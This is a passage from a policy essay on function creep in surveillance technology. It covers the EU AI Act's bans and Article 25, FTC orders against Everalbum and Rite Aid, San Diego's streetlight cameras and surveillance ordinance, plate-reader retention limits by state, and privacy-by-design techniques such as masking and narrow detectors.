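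The EU AI Act's scraping ban targets the method Clearview used to build its face database. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Clearview has apparently not paid its earlier European fines, and raising the maximum does not make fines easier to collect.

The ban on police use has exceptions. A member state can pass a law that lets police search live video to find missing people or suspects in certain serious crimes, or to stop an imminent threat to life. A judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. Other safeguards include registration and notification, according to a summary of the European Commission's guidelines by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

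Police can also avoid the ban by recording a crowd and searching the recording the next day. The Act classes this as high-risk because the identification is no longer live. Police can still identify a protester this way, though too late to pull her out of the crowd.

Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The rules for enforcing them took effect only on August 2, 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the bans work.

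### Duties when a system's purpose changes

The AI Act also has a rule about function creep. Anyone who changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider under *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk).

Suppose a railway company buys software that counts passengers, then sets it up to recognize people it has banned from its stations. The change turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is, because it now identifies people from a distance. The railway would have to manage the risks, document how the system works and show that it meets the Act's requirements before using it. The original supplier would have to hand over technical documents and describe known failures, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

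This comes close to what Koops wanted, since somebody has to acknowledge the change and defend it. But the rule doesn't forbid the new use, so a company willing to do the paperwork can go ahead. The supplier can also exempt itself from having to help by including one sentence in the product's terms. That makes repurposing harder, but the supplier could still willingly sell to customers who ignore the sentence.

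The rule is also not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July. It kept the existing bans and added two that took effect on December 2, but it postponed most of the high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote face recognition, those duties now apply from December 2, 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The original date was August 2, 2026. In the meantime, the GDPR still limits what a company can do with the personal data involved.

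### Orders to delete models

The United States has no comparable federal law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can make a company delete what it built from misused data. Its order against Ring required the company to delete products derived from old customer videos. An earlier case, against the photo storage company Everalbum, is a clearer example of function creep.

People used Everalbum's app, Ever, to back up their photos. The FTC alleged in 2021 that the company had taken millions of face images from those photos to train face recognition software. Everalbum then used the software in a service it sold to businesses under the name Paravision, for purposes such as security. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the face templates it had made without users' express consent, as well as any models or algorithms it had developed with their photos.

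The remedy takes away what the company gained, which a small fine would not do. But by then Everalbum had closed the app, and Paravision said it had already released a newer model trained without Ever users' photos. The company kept its customers and the expertise it had built.

In 2023, the FTC brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to warn staff about suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the models built from them, and was banned from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The ban had little effect because the chain closed its last stores in October 2025.

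In both cases the FTC acted years after the company had started using people's faces. The FTC also has to show that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly, so a company that discloses a new use clearly enough may avoid a deception charge.

### San Diego's streetlights

Some American local governments require a public vote before their departments use surveillance technology. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first such ordinance in 2016, and about two dozen local governments have followed. San Diego passed its ordinance in response to the streetlight dispute, and the law's history shows what these ordinances can do and how a city can weaken them.

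The San Diego streetlights approved in 2016 were supposed to save energy and report on traffic and parking, according to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024). Vice's *Streetlight Spy Cameras Have Led to a Massive Privacy Backlash* reports that the sensors were also meant to monitor air quality and could record audio as well as video. Police began using the video without the public knowing. They didn't need to install anything, because the equipment for counting cars already included a camera.

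Prosecutors also used the footage to convict a sheriff's deputy who had fatally shot a fleeing man, according to the San Diego Union-Tribune.

Cities Today reports that in September 2020 Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the city to deactivate the sensors and cameras until it had an ordinance. Times of San Diego's *City Council passes first reading of amended surveillance ordinance* (2022) reports that a police captain said the lights had lost their cellular connection but were still recording. When police wanted the footage, they asked other city departments to take the devices down and download it by hand.

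The council passed the ordinance in August 2022. A technology has to go through these steps:

1. The department adds the technology to an inventory and publishes reports on its use and likely effects.
2. It holds community meetings.
3. The Privacy Advisory Board, a volunteer panel of experts and residents, has 90 days to review the technology and make a recommendation.
4. The council votes on whether to allow it.
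5. The council reviews the approval every year.

Before the ordinance passed, the police chief, David Nisleit, told the council he would withdraw officers from federal task forces unless it made exceptions for the department. Technologies already in use had a year to go through the process. None had finished by the summer of 2023, so the council gave departments another three years.

In August 2023 the San Diego council approved cameras and license plate readers on 500 streetlights, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). This was the first major approval under the ordinance, which the city had written because of the system's predecessor.

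The council amended the ordinance in January 2024. Mayor Todd Gloria had complained, fairly, that it was too broad, since the city's list of surveillance technologies had grown to more than 300 and included Google Maps and software for email newsletters. But the amendments also exempted police databases and the fixed cameras that protect city property. A last-minute addition exempted software that police use to analyze data the council has already approved or exempted.

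That last exemption matters most for AI. A council might approve video so that detectives can review a shooting, and the police could later run new recognition software on the same video without another vote. Council member Sean Elo-Rivera said that software that "supercharges" an approved technology was "super concerning" to him. In April 2026, Axios reported that San Diego police had quietly signed a deal for new Flock products, including Nova, which has raised concerns because it connects people and their personal information through license plate data. Such software could be hard to regulate under an ordinance that exempts analysis.

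The yearly review was harder to avoid. In its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board urged the council to stop using plate readers until the police revised their annual report, and said that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance. The council voted 5 to 3 to renew the use of the readers anyway in December 2025, according to KPBS (2025).

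The council withdrew the authorization eleven months later. NBC 7 San Diego reports that three members who had supported the readers in 2025 changed their positions, two of them after learning how internal investigators had used them. The council could act through its annual vote, which its president moved up from December, without having to prove a breach of contract or wait for the contract to expire.

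*San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (Balc, 2026) reports that the city could not separate the license plate readers from the streetlight cameras in its nearly $12 million contract, so a council member asked for a vote on both. A city that wants to be able to reject one function later should buy it separately.

The ordinance didn't prevent a second surveillance network, but it gave opponents a published report to criticize and a required council vote each year.

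### How long the records last

Limiting how long police keep data makes later misuse less valuable because it leaves fewer records to search. The number of searchable records is the number of cameras times the records each makes per day times the number of days the system stores them.

A network of 100 license plate readers that each record 10,000 vehicles a day would produce a million records daily. If the police keep each record for 30 days, as EFF says San Diego did, they can search 30 million at any time, compared with about 2,100 if they delete each record after three minutes.

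New Hampshire has a three-minute limit. The table compares it with limits in several other states as of 2025. All of these limits have exceptions, typically for records that police need for an investigation.

| State | Ordinary limit | Records held by the 100 cameras |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | About 2,100 |
| Maine and Virginia | 21 days | 21 million |
| Minnesota | 60 days | 60 million |
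| Arkansas | 150 days | 150 million |
| Georgia | 30 months | About 913 million |

New Hampshire's three-minute limit on keeping plate records leaves enough time to check a plate against a list of stolen cars and alert an officer, but police can't look up where a car was yesterday. By the time they learn about a suspect's vehicle from a witness, the records would usually be gone. Under this rule, police in Providence could not have used such records to trace the Brown University gunman's car.

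A week looks like a better compromise. It would leave 7 million records in the example, 77 percent fewer than a 30-day limit would. By Flock's own figures, police would lose roughly a tenth of their searches. These may include some of the most important ones, such as those made when someone finds a body three weeks after a murder. Police can reduce this loss by preserving records for a specific case, but only if they learn of the crime in time.

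Automatic deletion works even if no one suspects misuse, which is its main advantage over an access log. But it doesn't remove copies that another agency has already saved, and a department can lengthen the retention period if no law sets it.

Access logs can reveal past misuse. Mountain View's police department audited its own system and found the unauthorized access that led the city to leave Flock. The chief turned off all 30 cameras on February 2, 2026, before the council voted, according to the City of Mountain View.

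Logs are less useful if the people responsible for oversight get incomplete information. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) acknowledges that other California agencies were briefly able to access the department's plate data after the system launched. The department had mistakenly left this out of the original report, which was supposed to inform the council's review.

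### Building the purpose into the device

The legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou have proposed "purpose limitation by design" for police AI, which means building a system to do what its legal purpose requires and as little else as possible, instead of relying on officers to follow a policy. They present it as a defense against both function creep and poor security. The two problems overlap because intruders and curious employees can both misuse abilities the system doesn't need.

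Developers can hold a perception system to its purpose by restricting what its software can recognize. A conventional object detector reports only the classes it was trained to find, so a parking sensor trained on cars, trucks and bicycles can't identify drivers. But the restriction is weak if the device also saves its video, since somebody can run different software on the recordings. San Diego's first streetlights could have counted cars, sent the totals to the city and deleted each image immediately. Police would then have had no video of a shooting, and prosecutors would not have had the footage of the deputy.

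A device can also capture less of the scene. *Reading Recognition in the Wild* (Yang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) examines how smart glasses could tell when their wearer is reading. The researchers, most at Meta, collected about 100 hours of recordings from 111 people. Their model combined eye movements, head movements and a small piece of the camera image around the point where the wearer was looking. It achieved good accuracy when that piece was a square 64 pixels wide, or 1/484 of the full picture. Eye movements sometimes helped detect reading even when the camera couldn't see the text.

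This shows that a useful function may need far less than a full view of the room. Yang and colleagues were mainly trying to save power and processing, though, and they suggest using the detector's small image to decide when to run heavier models that can read the text. Eye movements are also revealing, so the glasses may capture more about their wearer even as they capture less of bystanders.

When a device needs a full picture, it can mask parts of the image before storing it. San Diego's newer streetlight cameras masked private areas. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report Smart Streetlights* (2024) explains that the cameras recorded nothing behind the masks, so nobody could recover the hidden part, "even with a warrant". The report also promised that police would use the footage only after a serious crime, but that limit, unlike the masks, depended on officers following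 it.

Blurring is weaker because it leaves some information behind. Aufschläger and colleagues cite research in which software identified 95.9 percent of celebrities from blurred portraits. Faces in street video are smaller and less clear, so the rate would probably be lower. Their own method replaces each person with a generated figure in a similar pose but different clothes. Matching software found another picture of the same person on its first try 62.4 percent of the time before the replacement and 16.9 percent afterwards.

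That is a large improvement, but the test covered 700 people, so a random guess would have been right only about once in 700 tries. The replacements deliberately keep each person's build and pose, which may explain some of the remaining matches. The method also ran on two powerful graphics processors, so a doorbell would have to send the original video elsewhere before the people in it were replaced.

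The natural limit for face recognition is to recognize only people who have agreed to be enrolled, which OrCam's device for blind users makes possible. But a device usually has no way to check consent, so a jealous husband could enroll someone from a photo unless the software required her to take part, for instance by confirming on her own phone.

### Software updates

A manufacturer can undo the purpose limits it designs into a product. A list of permitted classes, a privacy mask and an enrollment rule are all software settings, and Meta's NameTag code reached millions of phones through ordinary app updates. Refusing all updates would be a poor answer, because connected cameras need security fixes.

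But an update can only work with the data and hardware that exist. It could remove San Diego's masks from future video, but it couldn't reveal what they hid in video already recorded. Exposure notification was protected in the same way because there was no central list of contacts for a later version to search. By contrast, if a company blurs faces on the screen but keeps the original video, an update can expose years of recordings.

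Hardware limits last even longer. Cities have used magnetic loops under the road to count cars for decades, and no software update can turn them into cameras. Installing loops requires roadwork, and they can't measure air quality or find a free parking space across the street, so a camera may look cheaper. The comparison should include the cost of overseeing the camera for as long as it stays up.

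Where a camera is necessary, the law can treat a software update as a new decision. Article 25 of the EU AI Act will do this when new software makes a system high-risk. A surveillance ordinance could require a vote before police run a new kind of analysis on old footage, with an exception for bug fixes and routine improvements. San Diego's 2024 amendment to its surveillance ordinance moved in the opposite direction.

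### When one model can perform any visual task

A general-purpose vision model makes it much easier to go beyond a list of permitted classes. A city that wanted its parking cameras to find people with backpacks used to need someone to supply or train a new detector, but with a general-purpose model an employee can type the request. The operator can filter such requests, but filtering requires guessing the user's purpose, and the operator may be the one who wants the new use.

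Rules based on a system's intended purpose are also less effective for general-purpose systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the purpose of these systems can be harder to discern. Article 25 explicitly covers them, so a police department that built a face search around a general-purpose model would probably take on a provider's duties. It is much less clear that an officer who types an unusual question has changed the system's intended purpose. If a company had misused a few thousand photos among a model's billions of training images, the FTC would also have to decide whether that justified ordering the model's deletion despite its many legitimate users.

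Bans on particular acts hold up better. The AI Act's ban on live identification applies to the search itself, whether police use a specialized face recognizer or a general-purpose model. Limits on capture and retention also still work, because even a very capable model can't search records that were never made or have been deleted. But it may extract more information from the records that remain. Blurring faces protects people less if the model can recognize someone by her coat and the bus stop where she waits every morning.

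Approval and logging can work if they cover what police ask the model as well as the use of the camera. A council could allow police to ask which vehicles passed the scene of a burglary, but require another vote before they ask the model to follow people on foot. The log should keep the full text of each request. That text is better evidence of an officer's purpose than the reason entered in a Flock search, because a request to find every woman who entered a clinic reveals what the officer wanted. Auditors would still need to compare some requests with case files, since a request to find one blue car may reveal very little.

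These limits hurt some products more than others. A fixed sensor that counts parking spaces needs very little data, so the public loses almost nothing if its capture is limited. A blind person using camera glasses needs answers to questions nobody can list in advance, such as whether a door is open or what a label says. Restricting the model to a few classes would ruin the glasses, but deleting each image after answering would usually leave them just as useful.

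If footage is deleted early, police will sometimes lack evidence they need, and nobody can know beforehand which evidence that will be. The streetlight footage of the deputy shows that victims of official abuse can need such evidence too. This is a reason to let police preserve footage quickly when they learn of a crime, and to let defense lawyers and people complaining about the police demand the same. It is a much weaker reason to keep a month of everyone's movements, since almost none of those records will ever help solve a case.
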